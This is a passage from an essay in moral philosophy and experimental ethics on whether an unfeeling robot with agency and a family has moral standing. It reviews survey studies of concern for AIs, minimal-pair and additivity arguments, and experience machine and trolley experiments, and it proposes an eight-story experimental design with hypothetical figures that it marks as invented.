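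Intelligence comes low in the table partly because no being in the study had none of it. To compare it fairly with the others, we can look only at the step from "somewhat" to "to a great extent". Subtracting the researchers' estimates gives these effects:

- expressing emotions: 22.1 − 10.1 = 12.0 points;
- intelligence: 8.4 points;
- cooperation: 17.6 − 9.9 = 7.7 points;
- autonomy: 10.6 − 6.2 = 4.4 points.

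In this comparison, using one's wits to achieve goals matters about twice as much as autonomy and roughly as much as cooperation. Emotional expression still matters more than any of the three.

Other features on the list also reflect agency. A being that tries to avoid damage is acting on a preference about what happens to it, which is all Kagan requires. The researchers included damage avoidance because it can suggest that a being feels pain, so it could also support his critics' view. If the effects add up, a being that is highly autonomous and strongly avoids damage gains 10.6 + 12.2 = 22.8 points, about as much as one that expresses a great deal of emotion. Agency may look weak in this experiment because it is split across several features, while emotional expression is a single feature.

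The largest estimate was for acting on moral judgements, though it was too close to the estimate for emotional expression to distinguish the two. Kagan's robot mother, who tells the scientist what he has no right to do, would presumably score well. Ladak and his co-authors suggest that people find AIs threatening and therefore care most about those with good intentions towards us. This would also explain the large effect of cooperation. It suggests that people might care less about an equally clever and moral robot mother if she threatened to bring an army.

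A humanlike body raised concern by about nine points more than a robot-like one, although body shape is weak evidence of plans or feelings. Kagan says that his robots are made entirely of metal, but he doesn't describe their shape. Many readers probably imagine something with a face and arms, especially when the mother comes running, and readers who imagine a less humanlike machine may care less.

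The researchers described beings as expressing emotions rather than feeling them, because some people think machines can't feel. Participants were free to infer feelings from the expression, so its effect may come from people who believed the being had feelings or from people who simply preferred expressive machines. Kagan's readers are in a similar position when they see the mother become angry.

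The experiment can't show whether agency is enough for moral standing, because participants had to choose one being from each pair. Even someone who thinks it is never wrong to harm a machine had to name the one it would be "more" wrong to harm. The choices reveal which features make people favour one being over another, and that bears more on status than on standing.

The averages could also hide what Kagan wants to know, because a conjoint study can produce the same average whether or not people care about unfeeling agents. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the beings express emotions, and that autonomy raises concern by 21.2 points for those beings but has no effect for the rest. The average effect would still be 10.6 points, even though nobody would care about autonomy in a being that showed no emotion.

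Ladak and his co-authors also asked 20 new participants to explain their choices. Almost half said they had chosen beings whose features made them seem more human. If that is typical, many of the eleven features may affect people's choices partly by making a machine resemble us. Kagan's robots have politics, industry and worried parents, so they resemble us in almost every way apart from biology and feelings.

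### The judges have a culture too

Kagan gives his robots a culture, but his readers' own culture may affect their verdict regardless of the story's details. Pauketat and Anthis looked for this effect by measuring people's beliefs and interests along with their moral concern for AIs.

The researchers' measures included techno-animism, the idea that technology has a soul, a life force or some degree of personhood, and how strongly people identified as science-fiction fans. To measure how far people excluded AIs from moral concern, they asked whether people agreed with statements such as "considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too". People one standard deviation higher in techno-animism were typically 0.38 standard deviations lower in exclusion. The same difference in science-fiction fan identity went with exclusion that was typically 0.36 standard deviations lower. Both associations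 remained after the researchers adjusted for age, politics, religion and how often people dealt with robots.

These people seem to have more concern for machines specifically, rather than for everyone. Neither measure clearly predicted participants' moral concern for a broad list that included neighbours, refugees, chickens and coral reefs.

The survey can't show causation. Watching films about mistreated robots may make people care about robots, but people who already care may also choose to watch those films. The measure of techno-animism is also a little imprecise. One of its statements was that the boundaries between humanity, nature and technology are "vague and interchangeable", which someone could accept without believing that machines have spirits.

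Scholars have linked techno-animism to Shinto beliefs and humanlike robots in Japan, which suggests that Japanese readers might object more to the dissection than Americans. Pauketat and Anthis couldn't test this because they surveyed only Americans, and differences between individuals in one country needn't match differences between countries. Jaeger and Bosten surveyed people in six countries, but they compared how people weigh mental capacities, not how they respond to robots with families and art.

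However, when asked whether a future AI's feelings would be worth as much as a human's, participants aged 18 to 25 averaged 3.6 out of 7, while those aged 58 to 76 averaged 1.8. The older group had only 22 people, and the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so the gap could be much smaller in the wider population.

If science-fiction fans turn out to be more willing to condemn the dissection, they could still be right, since they may have thought about such cases more than other people. But they have also seen many stories in which a robot that everyone calls unfeeling turns out to have had feelings all along. A reader who expects that twist hasn't accepted Kagan's stipulation that the robot can't feel.

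Banks asked people to describe in their own words how humans might treat robots well or badly. The 442 participants, chosen to be roughly representative of the United States, first watched a video of a robot introducing itself. The robot looked like a human, a spider or a one-eyed machine, but always had the same voice. Each participant then wrote about three kinds of moral concern from a list of six: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty.

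They easily imagined ways robots could benefit or suffer at human hands. Some of their ideas, such as affirming that a robot is a person or damaging its body, would fit easily into Kagan's story, while others, such as worshipping robots as gods, would not. Banks thinks a robot's perceived claim to moral concern may depend on whether people uphold or diminish the boundary between humans and machines. She also notes that even the kinder descriptions were somewhat utilitarian.

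The robot mother's angriest line is about the same boundary, since she denies that her child is a mere thing. But Banks asked people to imagine good and bad treatment, and their answers don't show that they believed anyone could wrong a robot. Most of us can write movingly about an object's loneliness without believing that it feels lonely.

### What nobody seems to have tested

These studies tested people's ties to robots, robots' objections on their own behalf, and robots' sadness about another robot's mistreatment. None varied whether the robot had a family. Connolly's sad bystanders come closest to the mother in Kagan's example, but the experiment didn't test whether people would care more if a bystander were the victim's parent.

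Researchers have also paid little attention to other aspects of robot society. Lima and colleagues showed people art by a machine, but not art that machines make for one another. Fraune and colleagues put robots and people on teams, but didn't study robots with communities and nations of their own. Participants in the conjoint experiment were told that humans had built the artificial beings, so it couldn't test whether evolving naturally makes a difference. None of these researchers compared a scientist who cuts up a robot out of curiosity with one who cuts up an identical robot to save lives.

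Some of these gaps exist for a practical reason. Laboratories can buy robots that object to being switched off, but not robots that have family relationships, so researchers would have to describe kinship among robots to participants. Participants would infer much more from the word "mother" than that one robot assembled another.

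## How can the features be separated in a fair test?

A fair test could describe the same robot with and without a mother. If readers object more to dissecting the robot with a mother, and nothing else has changed, the mother made the difference. Philosophers run this test by altering a case and consulting their own reactions, while psychologists give different versions to different people. Both methods face a problem that Kagan identified about thirty years before he wrote about the robots.

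### Changing one detail at a time

A minimal pair is two cases that differ in only one feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an example from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Smith kills and Jones only lets die, yet Rachels expects us to agree that Smith behaves no worse. He concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that if most killings are worse, something else about them must explain why.

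Some philosophers work through long series of such cases alone. According to a review of Frances Kamm's *Intricate Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kamm describes hypothetical cases and looks for principles that reflect her own intuitions about them. A patient philosopher can get through dozens of variants this way and notice things that a questionnaire would miss, but the drawback is that she knows what each variant is meant to test.

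A minimal pair for Kagan's story might change a single sentence. In one version the mother begs the scientist to stop, and in the other she stands beside the cage and says nothing. The robots' plans are the same in both, so if you mind the dissection less when she is silent, you were responding partly to the begging.

Agency is much harder to vary by itself. If the small robot can't plan or want anything, it can hardly protest either, and its mother is pleading for something closer to an appliance. Hill discusses a similar difficulty about killing in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*. A man who would rather kill than let die seems to have a worse character, so the two men in a pair of cases differ in more than what they do. One of Hill's suggestions is to accept a pair if every other difference results from the one being tested. That may work for his question, but it accepts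 too many pairs for Kagan's. A reader might mind the dissection of a thinking robot only because a thinking robot protests more movingly. The pair would still be accepted, because the protest results from the robot's agency, even though the reader is responding to the protest.

Hill also objects to pairs that would produce the same answer whatever the truth was. In a rival pair, a coin toss decides whether a man kills or lets die. Hill thinks that drawing attention to luck makes any two acts seem alike, so these acts would seem equally bad even if killing were worse. A screaming mother could spoil a test of agency in a similar way. If nearly everyone calls the dissection horrendous whether the child has elaborate plans or hardly any, her plea may have made both versions seem so bad that the plans couldn't make a difference. Some of the stories therefore have to leave out emotional pleas like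 hers.

### Kagan's warning about single pairs

Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) criticizes drawing a general conclusion from one pair of cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Rachels's argument assumes that any morally relevant feature makes a difference in every pair of cases where it alone varies. Kagan thinks this in turn assumes that each feature contributes a separate amount to a total.

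Kagan objects that someone could find another pair of cases in which killing seems far worse than letting die. Hill offers one. Jones wants his six-year-old cousin dead for the inheritance and is about to release a gentle but deadly gas. In one version, he notices that an accidental leak will kill the boy anyway, so he does nothing. In the other, he patches the leak and then releases his own gas. Hill thinks the killing is at least a bit worse. If one pair were enough to settle the general question, Rachels's pair and Hill's would together prove that killing both is and isn't worse than letting die. Kagan also asks why the features should add up rather than, for example, multiply.

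Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a view inspired by Kant on which the values of virtue and happiness don't simply add up. On this view, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. Happiness would therefore seem good if we compared two virtuous people, but bad if we compared two vicious people.

Brown nevertheless defends a kind of addition. He agrees that the simple rule,

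*v*(X and Y) = *v*(X) + *v*(Y),

is absurd, because it counts twice whatever X and Y have in common. If Y is just X again, the rule implies that *v*(X) = 2*v*(X), so *v*(X) must be 0 and nothing has any value. His own rule is

*v*(X and Y) = *v*(X) + *v*(Y if X),

where "Y if X" means that either X is false or Y is true. To the value of a person's being virtuous, you add the value of her being happy *if virtuous*. For a vicious person you add the value of a different claim, and it can be negative. Brown thinks Kagan's fallacy should really be called the "Naive Additive Fallacy". But his rule doesn't rescue the argument from a single pair, since the amount that happiness adds still depends on who is happy.

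Sometimes it makes little sense to ask how much each feature contributes. *Comparing apples with oranges* notes that biologists learn to dismiss the question of whether genes or environment contributed more to a plant's height, because a plant needs both to exist.

Suppose a reader's concern for a robot is the product of two scores, one for agency and one for having a family, each 1 if the robot has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Adding agency then raises concern from 0 to 1 for robots with families but leaves it at 0 for solitary robots. A philosopher who compared only solitary robots would conclude that agency was irrelevant, while one who compared only robots with families would conclude that agency alone determined concern.

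Kagan can therefore use his earlier argument to defend his newer one. Even if you would open up the solitary robot on its lifeless moon without qualms, the child's plans may still have influenced your verdict about the child.

But Kagan wants to say that agency is *enough* for moral standing, which would mean that a robot with plans and no family has standing too. Even a perfect minimal pair drawn from his civilisation would show only that agency matters in a society that includes mothers and musicians. Agency could matter a great deal there without being enough elsewhere. Kagan could reply that the solitary robot has standing but a lower status, so people mind less about it. To test this fairly, researchers should therefore ask participants directly about standing, as well as how bad the dissection is.

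### What happened to the experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give you any experience you liked while you floated in a tank. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Most people say they wouldn't plug in for life, and many philosophers take this to refute hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing that is good for us in itself. But plugging in also means abandoning the life you have, and people often prefer what they already have simply because they have it, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

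Felipe De Brigard tested the idea in 2010 by reversing the story. Participants imagined learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reports that 87% preferred to stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% if they were really a millionaire in Monaco. If people cared most about contact with reality, far more should have left for Monaco. But each group had only about 24 students, and the reversal still leaves a status quo bias, now in favor of the machine.

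Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger called Boris. Without knowing it, Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither is his normal life. Nearly all his best experiences were in the machine. Participants said which life would be better for Boris from now on. Rowland later repeated the study with the two lives equally enjoyable.

| Version | People asked | Favoured the machine |
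|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original, asked by Weijers | 79 | 16% |
| Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | 82 | 54.5% |
| Boris, with equal pleasure | 81 | 10% |

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, concluded that his improved case gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only our mental states make our lives go well. Rowland answers that many people who chose the machine for Boris may value reality but value pleasure more. When Rowland made pleasure equal, 73 of 81 participants chose reality. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine was safer or more pleasant.

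Rowland's version also has a weakness. When pleasure is equal, even someone who cares only slightly about reality has reason to choose it. The 90% figure therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not that they give it much. Similarly, if participants in a robot study chose only which of two dissections was worse, a large majority could pick the same one even if each of them saw only a slight difference.

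Weijers had also changed more than one thing between Nozick's story and his own. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), he gives the steps separately. Removing irrelevant distractions raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger raised it by another 12, and neutralising the status quo raised it by a further 12. So status quo bias explains at most about 12/40, or 30%, of the difference that people might have attributed to it. (Even that figure depends on the order of the steps. If the features interact, neutralising the status quo first could have made a larger or smaller difference.)

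Basil Smith suggested another explanation, that people want to stay put because they don't want to lose particular things they value, such as their friends. Weijers tested this with two new versions of the scenario. When 140 people considered leaving their family and friends behind in reality, 42% said they should enter the machine. When a separate group of 101 read that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, 68% said so. Weijers thinks people care about keeping their relationships, "bias or not".

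If readers of the robot mother case object more when the victim has a family, researchers will have found a cause of the verdict, but they won't yet have shown that the verdict is mistaken.

### Pushing a man off a footbridge

A runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people say you shouldn't, although most would pull a switch that sent a trolley away from five people and towards one. Pushing differs from pulling the switch in at least two ways. You use your own muscles on the victim, and you use his body to stop the trolley, whereas pulling the switch kills the one person only as a side effect.

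In 2009 Joshua Greene and his colleagues varied these two features independently. Muscular force made people object more when the victim's death was a means to saving the others, but not when it was a side effect. This is called an interaction, because the effect of force depended on whether the death was a means. If the researchers had tested only side-effect cases, they would have concluded that force doesn't matter, and from the footbridge case alone they might have concluded that people always object to it.

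### Eight versions of the robot story

A test of Kagan's story also needs to vary at least three features independently: agency, social surroundings and pleading. With two settings for each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 stories. Each participant should read only one, chosen at random, so that nobody can see what the researchers are varying.

In every version of the story, the robot is made of metal, formed naturally on another planet and is the size of an adult human. It feels nothing, and the story gives a plausible reason why. A scientist wants to cut it open out of curiosity. The other features vary as follows.

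- **Agency.** The complex robot makes plans years ahead, weighs one against another and changes its mind. The simple robot looks for sunlight to recharge itself and moves away from things that damage it.
- **Surroundings.** The robot either has parents and siblings in a town full of music and politics, or has never met another robot.
- **Pleading.** The robot either begs the scientist to stop or says nothing.

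A defender of Kagan will object that culture is itself an exercise of agency, so the victim's neighbours should be the ones who make the music. The story never says that the victim composes or votes. The victim can then be a simple robot that lives in the town without contributing to its culture, as a cat can live in Vienna.

In stories with a plea, the victim should be the one pleading, because a solitary robot has no mother to plead for it. If a mother pleaded in half of the stories and the victim in the other half, the researchers couldn't tell whether having a family or the identity of the speaker changed participants' responses. A follow-up study could bring the mother back and compare stories in which she pleads with stories in which she stays silent. A simple robot that pleads in full sentences will also seem less simple, so the plea should be short, and participants should rate how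 well the robot can plan. If the plea raises those ratings, the researchers haven't separated pleading from agency.

Both robots have agency in Kagan's sense, because even the simple one has preferences and acts on them. So if participants think the scientist wrongs both equally, this could mean either that all agents count or that agency is irrelevant. A ninth story would distinguish these possibilities by having the scientist cut up a rare metal formation that looks like the robot but has no goals.

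Participants should answer three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

1. How wrong is it to cut the robot open?
2. How strongly do you agree that this would wrong the robot itself, and not just someone else?
3. How likely is it that the robot feels anything?

Few people outside philosophy distinguish the first two questions, so the researchers should explain the difference beforehand, perhaps with Kagan's orchid and mouse.

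Here are invented average answers to the second question. They are not results from any study.

| Agency | Family and culture, pleading | Family and culture, silent | Solitary, pleading | Solitary, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 80 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Simple | 48 | 28 | 42 | 22 |

The main effect of agency is the average for complex robots minus the average for simple ones:

(80 + 60 + 50 + 30)/4 − (48 + 28 + 42 + 22)/4 = 55 − 35 = 20 points.

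Pleading and agency both have a main effect of 20 points, but pleading adds 20 points in every setting, while the effect of agency depends on whether the robot has a family and culture. Among robots that do, complex agency raises concern by (80 + 60)/2 − (48 + 28)/2 = 32 points. Among solitary robots, it raises concern by (50 + 30)/2 − (42 + 22)/2 = 8 points. The main effect of agency is the average of these two effects and isn't accurate for either kind of robot. The interaction is the difference between them, 32 − 8 = 24 points.

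Measuring an interaction takes more participants than measuring a main effect. If a study has 100 participants per story and individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points for the main effect and 8 for the interaction. That is precise enough to detect a gap of 24 points, but a small study could easily miss a gap of 10.

With these figures, readers would seem to care about elaborate plans mainly when the robot has a family and a culture around it. This could mean that agency matters only in combination with something else, or that it always matters but readers notice it only when the robot has others around it. To decide between these, researchers could ask readers to summarise the solitary robot's plans before giving a verdict. If the gap then shrinks, readers had probably been overlooking the plans.

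Other results would point elsewhere.

| Pattern | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The complex, solitary, silent robot scores high on the second question and low on the third, and the metal formation scores low on the second | People treat agency as enough for standing |
| Pleading raises both the second and third ratings | Pleading may work by making people suspect that the robot feels |
| All the stories score high on the first question and low on the second | People object for reasons outside the robot, such as what the act shows about the scientist |
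| Family raises the second rating but complex agency doesn't | Either ties matter more than plans, or simple agency is already enough |

The researchers should also look at individual answers, not just averages. An average of 30 for the solitary, silent robot could mean that nearly everyone is mildly inclined to grant it standing, or that three people in ten are certain it has standing and the rest are certain it doesn't.

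### Readers who don't believe the robot feels nothing

Some participants will think that the robot probably feels something, whatever the story says. The features under test may affect who doubts the story. If they do, leaving out the doubters can create an effect that isn't there, even though those participants have judged a different case.

Suppose 100 people read a story with pleading and 100 read the same story without it. Each group contains 50 tender-hearted people, who all answer 60 to the question of whether the robot is wronged, and 50 tough-minded people, who all answer 20. Pleading doesn't change anybody's answer, so both groups average 40. It does, however, make 40 of the tender-hearted people suspect that the robot can feel. If the researchers drop these 40, the remaining average in the pleading group is

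(10 × 60 + 50 × 20)/60 ≈ 27,

while the silent group stays at 40. Pleading now appears to make people care less.

The random draw made the groups comparable, but excluding participants afterwards undid that. Depending on who is excluded, the resulting bias can hide a real effect or exaggerate it. Fischer and Sytsma's zombie study may have had a milder version of this problem, because half the participants had already read the word "zombie" when the researchers selected those who accepted the description.

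Comprehension checks don't avoid the difficulty either. Knobe's *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* describes a study in which the experimenter told children that a boy called Andy didn't care whether his friend would be happy. When asked straight afterwards whether Andy cared, most three-year-olds said yes. Adults would presumably pass a test like that, but they can correctly repeat that the robot feels nothing and still doubt it.

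A safer test keeps everyone in the main analysis and measures scepticism before anyone reads about the robot, for example by asking whether a machine could ever feel. Researchers can then compare sceptics who read about a pleading robot with sceptics who read about one that doesn't plead, because the pleading can't have affected answers given beforehand. They could also randomly vary how fully the story explains the robot's lack of feeling. If pleading works by making people suspect that the robot can feel, a fuller explanation should weaken its effect.

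Another shortcut that can mislead is mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one thing's effect passes through another. Suppose pleading raises the second rating by 20 points and the suspected chance of feeling by 16 points, and that among people who read the same story, each extra point of suspected feeling goes with 0.75 points on the second rating. The analysis would then attribute 16 × 0.75 = 12 points to suspected feeling and the other 8 to everything else. A report might then conclude that 60% of the effect of pleading runs through a belief that the robot feels.

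But the researchers randomly assigned only the pleading, not people's beliefs about whether the robot could feel, so other explanations would produce the same statistical result. Tender-hearted people may give high answers to both questions without either answer causing the other. Some people may also first decide that the scientist is cruel and then infer that the robot must be suffering, as the psychological theory of "dyadic completion" proposes.

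A better test would also vary whether the robot feels pain. Half the participants would read that it does and half that it feels nothing, with a concrete explanation in each case. If pleading still makes a large difference among people who are sure that the robot feels nothing, then a suspicion that it has feelings can't fully explain the effect. This test is still imperfect, because researchers can't directly control what participants believe, and a robot that feels pain may also seem to have more interesting plans.

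### Would the answers be evidence about morality?

If the study finds that 60% of people think the scientist wrongs the complex, solitary, silent robot, Kagan might welcome the result, but a philosopher who disagreed with him could question its relevance. *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) makes this point in defence of arguments from cases. Such an argument relies on a premise about the case, not on everyone agreeing about it. Kagan's premise is that dissecting the child would be wrong, and a survey in which 40% of people disagree doesn't contradict that.

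The survey can still affect how much we should trust the premise. Kagan relies heavily on his own intuition about the case, and readers persuaded by his argument rely on theirs. If other thoughtful people have a different intuition, or share it only when someone in the scenario begs, Kagan and those readers have some reason to be less sure.

Edouard Machery, who ran the alien experiments with Sytsma, has a more general worry about philosophers' cases, which tend to be unusual and often separate features that go together in ordinary life. He doubts that our judgements are reliable in such conditions. Kagan's robots are a good example. Every creature we know that mourns, votes and writes music also feels, so nobody has practice in judging beings that do these things without feeling.

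A defender of thought experiments can reply that the purpose of a controlled comparison is to separate features. That explains why we need the unusual case, but it doesn't show that we can judge it well. The eight stories might help test whether we can. Machery's worry looks justified for this case if people's answers shift with small changes of wording that nobody thinks are morally relevant, and weaker if their answers stay steady.

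Other philosophers accept that ordinary people judge strange cases badly, but think philosophers do better because of their training. Trained readers would at least understand the phrase "something it would feel like", and they may be better at sticking to a stipulation.

But people who read a case well may still judge it badly. Kagan and Kriegel are both professional philosophers, and at least one of them is wrong about whether you wrong the robot. Hill and the followers of Rachels likewise reach opposite conclusions after years of studying minimal pairs. If the researchers surveyed philosophers too, they could find out whether training makes people less responsive to pleading. If it did, that would be a good reason to give philosophers' verdicts on the robots more weight, but we still wouldn't know which philosopher to believe when they disagree.

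Knobe is more optimistic about ordinary intuitions. He points out that philosophers have paid a lot of attention to studies that find differences in intuitions between groups, and very little to studies that find surprising similarities. Machery and his colleagues, for example, asked people from four cultures about Gettier cases, in which someone believes something true but is right only by luck. In all four cultures, people tended to deny that this was knowledge.

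Even strange patterns recur across different groups of people. Knobe found that American adults are more willing to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful, even if the person responsible didn't care about it either way. The researchers who told children about Andy found the same pattern in four-year-olds. In another study, people were more likely to say that a man had become someone else after a brain injury if his character had changed for the worse. Vilius Dranseika and colleagues tested this in six cultures and found a clear effect in five. Machery and Stephen Stich reply with a series of studies that show differences between groups. Knobe accepts that the differences exist but thinks the similarities in those studies are often more striking.

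If the intuition about robots were equally stable, it would be harder to dismiss as a quirk of Americans or science-fiction fans. But an intuition can be stable across cultures and still respond to the wrong thing. People everywhere might be moved by a begging child, for example, rather than by agency. Similarly, in one of Knobe's examples, people in many places seem to agree that a harmful side effect is more intentional than a helpful one, but it is far from obvious that harmfulness has anything to do with intention.

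### Does explaining an intuition discredit it?

Even if the eight stories show that most of the concern for the robot comes from the pleading, a critic would need an independent reason to distrust the intuition before calling it worthless. Hill distinguishes explanations that come with such a reason from "just so" stories, which merely describe a way the intuition could be mistaken. For example, you might be dreaming that you see your hand, but that possibility alone is no reason to doubt that you have a hand.

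Hill's example of a just-so story comes from Rachels and Kopeikin, who later defended Rachels's view. They suggest that people think killing is worse than letting die because the news often reports terrible killings and seldom reports cases of letting die. Hill replies that perhaps journalists report killings because people already think they are worse.

So far, there is little evidence that readers object to the dissection only because the mother begs. An experiment could show that pleading is a cause, but the critic would still need a reason to think that pleading misleads people. There is a fairly good reason to think so, because a recorded plea can be as moving as a person's, and nobody wrongs a recording by switching it off. Kagan could reply that the mother's plea draws attention to her plans, which a recording doesn't have. If so, readers should also feel concern for the quiet robot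 with the same plans once they have had time to notice those plans.

An independent reason to discount family's influence on the verdict is harder to find, since family and friendship may be good for a being even if it feels nothing. If an experiment showed that the verdict depends on the robots' families, this would count against Kagan's explanation without discrediting the verdict.

Explanations of why some people would happily cut the robot open also need testing. These people have spent their lives among machines that are bought, sold and thrown away, and this may have taught them not to care about anything made of metal. To test this, the researchers could make the robots in the scenario out of something softer, keep their agency and lack of feeling the same, and see whether those readers change their minds.
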